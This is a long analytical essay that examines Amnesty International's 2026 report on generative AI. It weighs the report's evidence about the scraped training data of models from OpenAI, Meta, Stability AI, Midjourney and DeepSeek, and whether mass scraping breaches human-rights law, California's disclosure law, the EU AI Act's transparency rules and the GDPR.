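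Amnesty could have supported its case much better with what is known about the first LLaMA's training data. Most of that data came from Common Crawl, according to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, and Meta also used Books3, a collection of around 200,000 books from pirate sites. Amnesty cites a news story about Meta and pirated books but doesn't mention that Common Crawl supplied most of the data, which matters more for privacy.

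Amnesty's other evidence is a remark by Mark Zuckerberg in early 2024. He said people had publicly shared hundreds of billions of images and tens of billions of videos on Meta's platforms, which Meta estimated was more than Common Crawl held. Amnesty infers that Meta trains its models on this material. The remark is mainly about what Meta has available, but the inference is probably right. Meta's privacy policy covers the use of people's content for AI, and Amnesty also cites a Euronews report from May 2025 that Meta was about to train on Europeans' posts.

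However, Meta already has these posts on its own servers, so a ban that covers only web scraping might not help people who object to this new use of their old photographs.

### Stability AI and Midjourney

Amnesty says that both image generators "rely on the LAION-5B image database for model training". Its source is an October 2023 Guardian opinion column about artists' lawsuits. The evidence is strong for Stable Diffusion and much weaker for Midjourney.

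Schuhmann and colleagues, who created LAION-5B, confirm the claim about Stable Diffusion. They name three parts of the dataset that went into the model: 2.32 billion images with English captions, 170 million high-resolution images, and 120 million images that a program had rated as attractive. The full dataset has 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, including 2.26 billion with captions in other languages and 1.27 billion with captions in no clear language, such as product names. Amnesty's "at least 2.3 billion images" is the size of the English part alone, which is close to what Stable Diffusion used.

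Amnesty also writes that "many" of the images came from Common Crawl, but all of them did. The creators started with about 50 billion images from there and discarded around 90%.

Schuhmann and colleagues, who created LAION-5B, also gave a warning that Amnesty overlooked. They strongly recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against using it for products without careful study of how the resulting models behave. Amnesty quotes a similar warning about CLIP, the model that filtered the images, but not this one about the training data itself. The creators were not entirely consistent, since they also presented Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model, as proof of the dataset's value.

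They had tried to filter out illegal images but expected some harmful ones to get through. According to a Bloomberg report that Amnesty cites, researchers found more than 1,000 images of child abuse in the dataset in December 2023.

At one point Amnesty wrongly says that Stable Diffusion needs LAION "to function". Stability AI needed the dataset only for training. This matters for any remedy, because deleting LAION-5B from the internet would leave every copy of Stable Diffusion working as before.

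Amnesty's only evidence that Midjourney used LAION-5B is the newspaper column. Schuhmann and colleagues don't mention Midjourney in their passage on image generators. The company may well have used the dataset, but Amnesty doesn't establish that it did. The broader charge of scraping is well founded, because Midjourney has admitted it. Its *AB2013 Documentation* lists "content crawled from the public web" among the company's sources, along with public repositories and non-public data from its users and other parties. Amnesty objects to the scraping whichever dataset is involved, so this admission helps its case more than proof that Midjourney used LAION-5B would.

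### DeepSeek

Amnesty lists DeepSeek among the companies whose products appear incompatible with human rights law, partly because of "massive data collection without consent". But it gives no details of DeepSeek's training data. It reports only that the company released its R1 model in January 2025, that American technology shares fell, that Chinese authorities adopted the model, and that the model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

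The charge is probably correct anyway. In the model card for DeepSeek-V4, a document that describes the model for its users, DeepSeek says that publicly available information on the internet is one of the two main categories of data it uses in pre-training. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. DeepSeek also says that it strictly complies with personal privacy law, but outsiders can't easily check this.

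### How much the errors matter

The errors about GPT-3 and LAION-5B mostly understate the scale of the scraping, so correcting them would strengthen the report. Like the report's technical slips, they don't undermine its conclusion.

Amnesty's reliance on old models is a more serious weakness, because Amnesty wants states to ban products that people use now. A regulator enforcing such a ban would need evidence about each product, and a table from 2020 is not evidence about a model from 2026. Better evidence was available when Amnesty published on 28 May 2026. OpenAI had posted its California disclosure by January, and Midjourney had published a summary of its training data under EU law on 17 March. Amnesty cites neither document in its section on scraping.

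Amnesty's definition of unlawful scraping also depends on what a company did to keep personal data out, so proof of scraping is not enough. Amnesty calls this process unclear at OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI told Amnesty that it limits personal information in training, for instance by leaving out sources that bring together a lot of it, but Amnesty has not verified this. Amnesty argues that scraping should count as unlawful where a developer neither reveals the origin of its data nor excludes personal data. In effect, this counts a company's silence against it, and how fair that is depends partly on what the law already makes companies reveal.

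### California's disclosure law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, also called the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems for public use in the state must publish a description of their training data online for each system and each later release. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists exemptions for security, aircraft operation and national defence.

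The law requires a summary covering 12 categories of information, including whether the data contain personal information. But the summary need only be "high-level", a term the law doesn't define. The law also has no compliance mechanism, as the lawyer Warrington Parker pointed out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*.

OpenAI's disclosure covers all its systems in five short paragraphs. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that OpenAI's disclosure touches on each of the 12 categories and that Anthropic chose a more structured format. Goodwin expected other developers to copy these two. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described both filings as broad and well short of dataset-level detail.

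xAI objected even to this and challenged the law in court, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and was unconstitutionally vague because it left terms such as "high-level" and "datasets" undefined, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The vagueness argument has some merit, but OpenAI's five paragraphs make the trade secrets argument harder to accept.

The California documents are still useful for Amnesty's purposes because they establish, in the companies' own words, that OpenAI uses public data, some of which may be personal, and that Midjourney crawls the web. But they don't give quantities, name websites or distinguish between models.

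### The EU's training summaries

The text of the EU's AI Act goes further. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until 2027 to comply. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights.

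Providers must follow a template that the European Commission published on 24 July 2025. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". A provider gives the size of the data, within a broad range, and the date when collection ended, separately for text, images, audio and video. It also answers yes or no to whether it used each type of source.

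The ranges are very wide. For text, the choices in Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. GPT-3's 499 billion tokens and a dataset twenty times that size would fall in the same range. In *EU AI Act training transparency*, Kieran Maynard compared the summaries and concluded that the template limits by design how much any one summary can reveal.

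Companies were slow to use the template. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November, both with only very brief descriptions of the training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a comparison by a digital policy group, found that these descriptions were far less detailed than the template. When Maynard last updated the comparison, around mid-2026, seven providers had filed summaries for eleven models.

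Enforcement seems to have helped. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found 39 summaries in early August 2026 and 80 by early December. It grades them with a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, with one mark for transparency and another for usefulness. The December list in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives this picture of the six companies in Amnesty's report:

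| Company | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models without a required summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | none listed |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | none listed |
| Midjourney | 1 | D | D+ | none listed |
| Stability AI | none | – | – | none listed |

The last column is the researchers' preliminary judgement, and they may have missed documents that are hard to find. OpenAI's summaries cover GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-5.6 Sol or the video generator Sora 2. GPT-5, the model whose data Amnesty couldn't trace, is on neither list. Meta's summaries cover its newer Muse models, which Amnesty didn't examine. Of the 64 graded summaries, only the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 got a worse grade than DeepSeek's and Midjourney's.

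The low marks reflect specific omissions. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most providers named datasets such as Common Crawl but didn't say which version they had used. Each version contains different pages. If a company named the version, Nora Vell could check whether her page was in it, but she still wouldn't know whether the company's filters had removed it.

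The template also asks which domains a provider's own crawlers visited, but in August no provider had named specific websites. Some didn't name their crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them. Others described their filters with phrases such as "may use", so readers couldn't tell whether they had filtered anything. Google issued one document for a family of models, even where it had trained them differently.

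The EU's AI Office is now investigating compliance and can impose fines. The large companies can't put all the blame on the template, because some small developers have done much better with it. The French company Pleias received the top grade in both categories for one summary, and the Swiss AI Initiative got an A and an A+ for its Apertus model. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article by researchers behind the grading method, also found that open-source developers were ahead. These developers have less to hide from competitors, since many of them already publish their data. But their summaries show that a company can describe the sources of its training data in far more detail than OpenAI, Google or Meta has chosen to.

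## Does mass scraping violate the human right to privacy?

Amnesty International makes a good case that mass scraping interferes with the right to privacy and that governments must regulate it. But Amnesty doesn't show that scraping without consent always violates that right, which it would have to do to justify banning every product built that way. The argument's weakest claim is that indiscriminate collection can never be proportionate.

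Amnesty International spreads the argument over several chapters. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects personal information, even when it is public.
2. An interference with privacy must have a clear basis in law and a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate to that aim.
3. Indiscriminate mass collection of personal data without people's knowledge or consent is never proportionate.
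4. Most large commercial generative AI systems depend on such collection.
5. These systems are therefore incompatible with the right to privacy.

The companies' own disclosures largely bear out the factual claim that the systems depend on scraping. The legal claims are more open to dispute.

### Where the rules come from

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. The Covenant is a treaty that binds the states that have ratified it, and companies can't be parties to it. China, where DeepSeek is based, has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

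The article does not list permitted exceptions, as the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) points out in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014). The three-part test therefore comes from interpretation, mainly *General Comment 16* (1988) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant. The Committee takes "unlawful" to mean that any interference needs a basis in law, and "arbitrary" to mean that even a lawful interference must be reasonable in the particular circumstances.

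A later report under the same title, OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2018), sums this up as legality, necessity and proportionality. An interference must serve a legitimate purpose, be the least intrusive way of achieving it, and leave the essence of the right intact.

Under the UN Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council has endorsed, companies should avoid harming people's rights, check continually for such harm, and help repair any they cause. This responsibility applies even where a government fails to do its part.

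| Source | Addressed to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17 of the Covenant | states | yes, on those that have ratified it |
| General Comment 16 | states | no, but it carries great weight |
| OHCHR's 2018 report | states and companies | no |
| UN Guiding Principles | states and companies | no |

Strictly speaking, the six companies cannot violate Article 17, but a government can by failing to protect people from them. This fits Amnesty's main demand, which is for states to impose a ban.

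### Public information

OHCHR clearly supports the claim that Article 17 covers public information. Amnesty quotes OHCHR's example of a government watching a marketplace or train station, and its conclusion that sharing information publicly does not leave it unprotected, but omits the most useful sentence, which comes between them. In that sentence, OHCHR writes that collecting and analysing publicly available information about someone on social media also affects the right to privacy. OHCHR adds that collection alone affects this right, because the person loses some control over the information.

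The European Court of Human Rights has reached similar conclusions under a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the Romanian intelligence service kept a file on a man's student days and political activities from decades earlier, and some of the details were false. The court held that even public information can be part of private life when the authorities systematically collect and store it.

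*Satakunnan Markkinapörssi and Satamedia v. Finland* (2017) is closer to scraping because the collectors were companies. Tax records are public in Finland, and two companies had published the incomes of about 1.2 million people. The Finnish authorities prohibited publication on that scale, and the companies complained that the ban violated their freedom of expression. The court sided with Finland, holding that people can rely on their right to privacy even for neutral data if someone collects and spreads it in bulk.

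The Finnish case supports Amnesty's argument because the court treated bulk reuse as separate from the original publication. But the court decided only that Finland was allowed to stop the companies, not that it had to. The companies had also printed people's names next to their incomes, whereas an AI developer mostly wants text for its general patterns.

*The Global Privacy Gap* (MacPhail, 2026), written for the campaign group Geneva International Centre for Justice, gives a philosophical reason for protecting public information, drawn from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Nora Vell, the piano teacher in the invented example, put her telephone number online so that parents could ask about lessons, and adding it to a training dataset doesn't fit that purpose.

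The theory explains how someone can misuse a telephone number even when it is public. It is less helpful for deciding which misuses a government should prohibit, because a historian who quotes Nora Vell's page in a study of small-town music teaching also takes it out of context. Copying her page interferes with her privacy, but many interferences with privacy are lawful.

### A test written for governments

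Amnesty's version of the three-part test requires "clear, precise laws" with judicial oversight, and its examples of legitimate aims are national security and public order. This suits a police wiretap but is an odd test for a company, because private parties, unlike governments, generally don't need legal authority to do something the law doesn't forbid. If every private use of personal data needed a specific law and a judge, a local newspaper could hardly name the performers in a concert review.

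Amnesty's best reply is that states have a duty to protect people from one another as well as from the state. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote in 1988 that Article 17 covers interference by "natural or legal persons", which includes companies, and that the law must regulate how private bodies gather personal information on computers. OHCHR says such laws should require a company to state a legitimate purpose and to use personal data only in ways that are necessary and proportionate to that purpose.

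So necessity and proportionality apply to companies through the laws that states must pass. OHCHR's wording does not rule out a commercial purpose. But states have some choice in how they protect people, and a ban is only one option. To justify a ban, Amnesty would need to show that weaker measures can't protect people adequately.

The 1988 comment also gives little guidance on this subject. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has argued for replacing it, partly because the Committee wrote it before the internet became central to people's lives. The ACLU's *Informational Privacy in the Digital Age* proposes a new text that explicitly states the duty to protect people's information from private parties. The existing text mentions private parties, but it doesn't explain when collection by a company becomes arbitrary or how far the protection extends to information people have published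 themselves.

The UN Guiding Principles offer a test better suited to companies. Under them, a harm's severity depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Amnesty mentions these criteria but doesn't apply them to scraping. Scraping affects an enormous number of people, and it's hard to reverse, because deleting a web page doesn't change a model already trained on it. The harm is probably slight for most people, but it could be serious for someone whose passport or medical record is in the dataset. On these criteria, companies should prioritize finding and removing the most sensitive material.

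### Consent and knowledge

Article 17 doesn't require consent for every use of personal data, and General Comment 16 doesn't mention consent. OHCHR writes that companies and governments should have people's consent "or another legitimate basis laid down in law". European regulators take a similar view of scraping. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft EU guidelines, reports that consent is generally not workable at scale and that companies will mainly have to rely on legitimate interests.

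Amnesty seems to accept this in its chapter on legal standards. It writes that the legality of scraping may depend on consent, but also on whether the collection serves a legitimate interest, whether the data are accurate and secure, and whether people can exercise their data protection rights. In its final analysis, Amnesty leaves out these other considerations and calls bulk scraping a mass invasion of privacy because it includes personal data and happens without knowledge and consent.

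Amnesty's argument is stronger when it concerns what people know about the use of their data. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, everyone should be able to find out whether personal data about them are held in automatic files, what the data are, and what they are for. They should also be able to have the data corrected if wrong, or deleted if collected illegally. The EDPB likewise sees people's lack of awareness as a particular risk to their rights.

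Nora Vell has no practical way to learn whether OpenAI's or Google's datasets contain her page. A company that keeps its dataset can search it for her name, even though it might argue that a dataset of trillions of words isn't a file about her.

Amnesty could have built a strong case on this secrecy alone, supported by a specific passage from the Committee. But the natural remedy would be a right to inspect the datasets, which is much weaker than a ban.

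### Can indiscriminate collection be proportionate?

Amnesty's "never" comes from its work on surveillance, where it has support. OHCHR rejects secret mass surveillance by states because nobody can assess whether it is necessary and proportionate for each person affected. Nobody can make that assessment for a crawler that copies billions of pages either. But OHCHR was writing about governments that secretly intercept emails, calls and browsing records, none of which people had published.

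"Never" goes further than European case law, even for secret interception. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), in which Amnesty International was one of the applicants, the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception had violated the right to privacy because it lacked sufficient safeguards. The court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if the safeguards are good enough. It's hard to see, then, why a company could never collect public web pages in bulk, whatever precautions it took.

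Amnesty could answer that national security is a more important aim than selling a chatbot, and can justify a larger intrusion. That's a fair point, but it depends on weighing the aim against the intrusion, and Amnesty does very little of that. It writes that indiscriminate collection "has been established as being incompatible with the proportionality test" without citing any authority. The only footnote in that part of the report refers to Amnesty's own 2019 study of Google and Facebook. Amnesty doesn't discuss what the companies are trying to achieve or whether anyone benefits.

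Search engines would also violate the rule. They copy pages in bulk without asking, and they expose people more directly, since anyone who types in Nora Vell's name can find her number. Web archives and some academic research would violate it too. OHCHR warns that overbroad privacy rules can unduly restrict news reporting, artistic expression and scientific research. Amnesty's privacy analysis doesn't address this problem.

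There is a good reply based on necessity, though. A search engine has to store a piano teacher's name and number to help people find her, but a language model could learn just as much about how music teachers describe their lessons from a copy of the page with invented details. OHCHR wants companies to limit the data they use, and to anonymise it or replace identifying details whenever possible, so a company that could have removed Nora Vell's number and didn't has a weak defence.

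The company can't strip out every name, because a chatbot should know who the prime minister is, and filters miss a lot. But that doesn't excuse training on private telephone numbers and passports that a filter would have caught. I think this is the best human rights argument against current practice, and Amnesty barely develops it. The argument supports a duty to filter rather than an end to scraping.

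### The comparison with facial recognition

Amnesty's comparison with facial recognition is fair when it comes to how companies collect the data. The same photographs could be used for both facial recognition and generative AI, since open image datasets contain many unblurred faces.

Facial recognition systems and language models use scraped data very differently. A facial recognition system stores measurements of people's faces in a database and compares each new face with them to find a match. It needs that database every time someone uses it, whereas a finished language model runs without its training data. Clearview AI, which several European regulators have penalised for scraping faces, sells this kind of facial recognition. OHCHR considers biometric data particularly sensitive because it is inseparable from the person and others can use it to track them.

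Clearview would have no product if it removed every identifiable person from its database, whereas OpenAI could remove Nora Vell from its training data without anyone noticing.

Amnesty can still argue that collecting personal data interferes with privacy whatever the purpose, and OHCHR agrees. Amnesty also warns that governments could build generative AI into their surveillance tools. A model that has memorised someone's address can act a little like a database on that person, although the evidence that this happens to private individuals is mixed.

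These replies show that scraping for AI carries some of the same risks as facial recognition. But Amnesty's absolute objection to facial recognition depends largely on what the technology does to the people in the database, and this part of the objection doesn't apply to generative AI. The difference in purpose makes the intrusion less severe, but it also makes the personal data less necessary, which counts against the AI companies.

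### Three definitions of unlawful scraping

Amnesty wants to ban products built on "unlawful web scraping", a term it defines in three different ways. In the press release, it defines the term as "the bulk and mass collection of training data through the web", which covers all large-scale scraping, even of non-personal data such as weather tables. In its formal recommendation to states, Amnesty limits the definition to bulk collection without safeguards against taking personal data without consent. In chapter 6, it writes that scraping should count as unlawful where developers aren't transparent about the origin of their data and have no process for excluding personal data.

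The choice of definition makes a big difference. The table applies each one to four imaginary companies, all of which scrape the web in bulk:

| Company | Press release | Recommendation | Chapter 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides its sources and keeps personal data | unlawful | unlawful | unlawful |
| Publishes its sources and keeps personal data | unlawful | unlawful | allowed |
| Hides its sources and filters out personal data | unlawful | probably allowed | allowed |
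| Publishes its sources and filters out personal data | unlawful | probably allowed | allowed |

The "probably" is there because most filters work after the crawler has copied a page. If "protection" means that the crawler must never copy personal data, hardly any company would qualify.

Chapter 6 joins the two failings with "and", so scraping is unlawful only if a company is guilty of both. This gives a strange result for the second company, which could train on people's passports as long as it said where it found them. Amnesty may have meant that either failing is enough, in which case only the fourth company's scraping would be lawful.

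The press release's definition is the hardest to defend because it includes data such as weather tables, which have nothing to do with the right to privacy in Article 17. A ban this broad would also cover developers who publish their data and try to clean it, such as the makers of the open dataset Dolma.

The recommendation is much easier to defend, because a company that takes no precautions can't claim to have chosen the least intrusive method. But the ban may not cover the best-known products. ChatGPT could fall outside it if leaving out sources full of personal information, as OpenAI says it does, counts as protection.

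Amnesty answers that none of the models it examined has shown appropriate safeguards, but it doesn't say how well a filter would have to work. To condemn the leading products as a group, Amnesty needs either the broad definition, for which its legal argument is weak, or evidence about each company's filters, which it doesn't have.

### From "risk" to "incompatible"

Amnesty's conclusion also varies in strength. Early in the report, Amnesty writes that some generative AI tools "risk violating privacy laws". In chapter 6, it writes that scraping for AI risks violating the right to privacy, and in the next sentence that bulk scraping "constitutes a mass invasion of privacy by design". In the closing chapter, it writes that the main products "appear incompatible with aspects of" human rights law. On the report's web page, Amnesty calls systems based on unlawful scraping "fundamentally incompatible"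 with that law. JURIST repeated the stronger version, reporting a violation of the right to privacy.

Saying that a product risks violating people's rights is different from saying that it violates them. The usual response to a risk is to assess it and add safeguards. A ban needs either a finding that the product violates rights or an argument that the risk is too grave to accept. Amnesty often describes the violation itself as a risk, which fits its evidence better than saying a violation has occurred, but then asks for a ban as though it had proved one. It could instead have said that the collection has already happened and that leaks and misuse are future risks.

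Amnesty also has to show that collecting data unlawfully makes the resulting product unlawful too. If a company did break the law when it copied Nora Vell's page, General Comment 16 would let her ask for the data to be deleted, but it doesn't cover products made with the data.

OHCHR comes closer in its 2018 recommendations, where it asks states to ensure that data-intensive systems are deployed only when states can demonstrate that the systems are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Amnesty's privacy analysis doesn't mention this recommendation, though it would have been useful support. The recommendation isn't binding, and its wording suggests that OHCHR was thinking mainly of governments' own systems.

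### UN bodies on AI and data collection

Several UN experts and bodies took up related questions in 2025 and 2026. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) studied companies and governments that buy and use AI systems, rather than the collection of training data. In March 2026, Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN's independent expert on privacy, presented a report more directly relevant to scraping. It concerns companies that collect personal data from people in countries where the companies have no presence.

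According to MacPhail, Brian Nougrères found that existing international rules mainly cover transfers, in which someone in one country sends data to another, and don't adequately cover companies that collect data directly from abroad. A foreign crawler on Nora Vell's website fits the second case quite well, although the report focuses particularly on cookies and other tracking tools. Brian Nougrères recommended a binding treaty.

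The proposal is awkward for Amnesty because, if Article 17 already clearly prohibited mass scraping, states would need better enforcement more than new rules. However, a right can exist without any practical means of enforcing it across borders. In the debate, China and Ecuador wanted a new treaty, while Estonia and the Nordic countries pointed to existing European agreements. The African Group recalled that Article 17 already protects privacy. *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), acknowledges the risk of loopholes where local data protection law doesn't apply.

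MacPhail goes further and argues that foreign companies interfere with peoples' right to self-determination under Article 1 of the Covenant when they extract behavioural data. That argument concerns companies that predict and influence what people do, so it fits targeted advertising better than scraping a piano teacher's page.

OHCHR published a report on AI on 18 June 2026, three weeks after Amnesty's. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) describes human rights due diligence as the OHCHR report's central concept. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, an article from a civil society project, adds that these checks should be continuous and include training data. Amnesty also asks for such checks, but in addition to the ban.

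A day earlier, the UN Human Rights Council had discussed a report by Irene Khan, the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression. The Geneva International Centre for Justice (2026) reports that Khan warned about the rapid expansion of AI and surveillance technology and about the growing concentration of power.

The United Nations Human Rights Council recognised in a resolution on digital privacy that AI can affect the right to privacy "without appropriate safeguards", and that the risks can and should be avoided or minimised. Amnesty's recommendation contains a similar definition, under which the legality of scraping depends on the precautions a company takes.

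## Does European data protection law allow scraping for AI training?

European data protection law allows some scraping for AI training. The GDPR has no rule that bans or permits web scraping. A company that scrapes personal data needs a legal ground, and for AI training the only realistic one is legitimate interests. Whether a company can rely on it depends on how much personal data it takes, whether it needs that data, and how it protects the people concerned. A company that scrapes carefully can probably meet this standard, at least for ordinary personal data, but one that takes everything it can reach probably can't.

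Unlike Article 17 of the Covenant, the GDPR binds companies directly, so regulators can apply it to OpenAI or Google without a new law.

### Public data and consent

Suppose Nora Vell, the invented piano teacher, lives in the EU. Her telephone number is personal data even though anyone can look it up. Copying, storing and sorting the page all count as processing her data.

Publishing her number doesn't mean she has agreed to AI training either. Consent under the GDPR has to be for a specific purpose. The EDPB writes in its draft guidelines of July 2026 that putting personal data on an open web page does not amount to consent to scraping. The lack of a robots.txt file, in which site owners list the pages that crawlers should leave alone, doesn't count as consent either.

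But a company may not need her consent. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) confirms that none of them ranks above the others. So scraping "without consent", which is central to Amnesty's complaint, doesn't necessarily break EU law.

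Legitimate interests is the only one of the six grounds that might fit a chatbot developer. The developer has no contract with Nora Vell, no law obliges it to copy her page, and it isn't performing a public task. Consent isn't workable at this scale because a scraper usually can't identify everyone whose data it collects.

### Two invented scrapers

A company that relies on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test. It must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

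Two hypothetical companies in the EU, Omnia and Sift, are each building a chatbot. Omnia's crawler follows every link it finds, including links to patient forums, children's social networks and websites that refuse crawlers, and Omnia keeps everything it collects. Sift excludes those sites before it starts crawling. It also removes telephone numbers, email addresses and identity numbers, and replaces the names of private people with placeholders where its software recognises them. Anyone can ask Sift to leave out their data, before or after the crawl, without giving a reason.

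Both companies pass the first step. An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB has accepted developing a conversational assistant as an example, and wanting to make money doesn't disqualify either company. If a developer hasn't decided what its model is for, the EDPB recommends that it at least state the objective, such as whether the project is commercial or scientific.

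They differ at the second step, which is whether an equally effective but less intrusive method exists. The EDPB doesn't object to large datasets as such, but it expects developers to work out which personal data they need before they start, and it suggests narrower collection criteria or synthetic data as alternatives to scraping the internet broadly. Omnia's chatbot doesn't need Nora Vell's telephone number, and Sift's method shows that a developer can leave such numbers out.

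Omnia could reply that Sift's chatbot is worse, so Sift's method isn't equally effective. This argument is reasonable for some material. For example, a model might learn from a patient forum how people describe their symptoms, which medical textbooks don't teach well. But millions of private telephone numbers seem unlikely to improve any chatbot.

The third step is a weighing exercise in which the EDPB considers how sensitive the data are, how many people the scraping affects, what could happen to them, and what they could reasonably expect. People who made their data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to use the data. Users can expect AI developers to scrape a sharing platform that warns about scraping and does nothing to prevent it, but not one that blocks crawlers and forbids AI training. So Nora Vell, who published her own number on an open page, has a weaker case than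 a patient who posted in a forum that tried to keep crawlers out.

Privacy International makes the good point that hardly anyone before 2022 would have expected companies to train language models on their posts. The EDPB accepts only that people today may be aware of such reuse, and says this doesn't hold for every purpose or every kind of data. Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, which makes this part of the test harder for both companies to meet.

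| Step | Omnia | Sift |
|---|---|---|
| Is the interest legitimate? | yes | yes |
| Does the company need the personal data? | not all of them | probably |
| Do people's interests outweigh the company's? | probably | probably not |

Sift can't be certain of passing the balancing test. The EDPB gives an example of a text developer for which the test "may generally be considered as met", but the conditions are strict. The developer uses only open pages on which people clearly made the content public themselves. It leaves out copyrighted works whose owners have objected, takes steps against memorisation, helps people exercise their rights, and names its sources. If Sift crawls a local newspaper article that mentions Nora Vell's concert, Sift no longer matches the example, because she didn't publish the article, and much of the web likewise consists of people writing about other people.

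Sift's precautions may also not all count in its favour, because the EDPB says that measures the GDPR already requires are not extra safeguards in the weighing. Sift's unconditional right to object goes beyond the law's minimum, so it should count. It is less clear how much the filters add, because excluding unnecessary data is already a legal duty, yet the EDPB also lists it among the extra safeguards.

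Neither company could avoid the test by downloading someone else's archive. According to the EDPB, the organisation that scrapes and the developer that reuses its dataset are in principle each responsible for their own part. The guidelines don't cover organisations that scrape only to supply data to others, a group that seems to include Common Crawl, but the GDPR may still apply to them.

### How firm is the guidance?

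European regulators took years to become this specific. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the EDPB set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023, but its May 2024 report contained only "preliminary views" because national investigations were still going on. The Irish regulator then asked for a common position while it was in talks with Meta about training on users' posts. The EDPB responded with Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, which sets out the three steps but leaves national authorities to assess each case.

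National regulators were reaching similar conclusions. The Information Commissioner's Office, which applies the UK's version of the GDPR, concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interests was the only ground available for training on scraped data, and that developers had to show why they couldn't get the data another way. In June 2025, the French regulator, the CNIL, accepted the same ground provided that developers decide in advance what to collect, delete irrelevant data, and avoid sites that clearly refuse scraping.

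The EDPB's July 2026 guidelines are the most detailed so far, but they are still a draft. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026 and may change the text. Even the final version won't bind the courts. In *Caught in the web*, the law firm Slaughter and May reads the draft as a set of practical steps towards lawful scraping, for which "the bar remains high".

Regulators therefore broadly agree that scraping for AI training can be lawful, and that taking everything is not the way to do it.

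### Telling people

When a company gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires it to inform that person within a month. It has to explain who it is, what data it has, where they came from, why it wants them, and what rights the person has. A company that scrapes a forum can't easily contact everyone who has posted there.

Article 14 has an exemption for cases where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns that companies outside archiving, research and statistics should not rely on it routinely. They have to weigh the effort of informing people against how not knowing would affect them, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards.

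Two of the EDPB's examples show how the duty to inform people individually varies. In one, a developer collects up to 20 years of forum and social media posts that contain no direct identifiers, and doesn't have to contact thousands or millions of authors. In the other, a developer collects two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and must inform each of them.

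Sift benefits from its own filters. Once it has removed telephone numbers and email addresses, it can't contact anyone, and the GDPR doesn't oblige a company to keep identifying details solely to comply with the law. Omnia has kept millions of addresses it could write to, so it can't claim that contacting people is impossible, though it could still argue that contacting so many would be disproportionate.

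Even a company that qualifies for the exemption must publish the information. The EDPB wants this notice to list the sources as fully as possible, and recommends a searchable list of web addresses with collection dates, which would let Nora Vell look up her own page. The training summaries that large developers publish under the AI Act are less detailed.

### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR is the biggest legal obstacle to scraping. It prohibits processing data that reveal, among other things, someone's health, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Having a legitimate interest isn't one of them. One exception covers data that the person has clearly made public. It could apply to a blog post about the writer's own illness, but not to a newspaper article about someone else's illness, and a crawler can't reliably tell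 the two apart.

The audits of open datasets suggest that any large scrape will contain some sensitive data. Under a strict reading of Article 9, processing any of these data would be unlawful unless an exception applied, which would put Sift in breach as well as Omnia.

The EDPB's solution comes from a case about search engines. In *GC and Others* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to a company that indexes the whole web, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator had to act when someone asked it to remove a search result about them.

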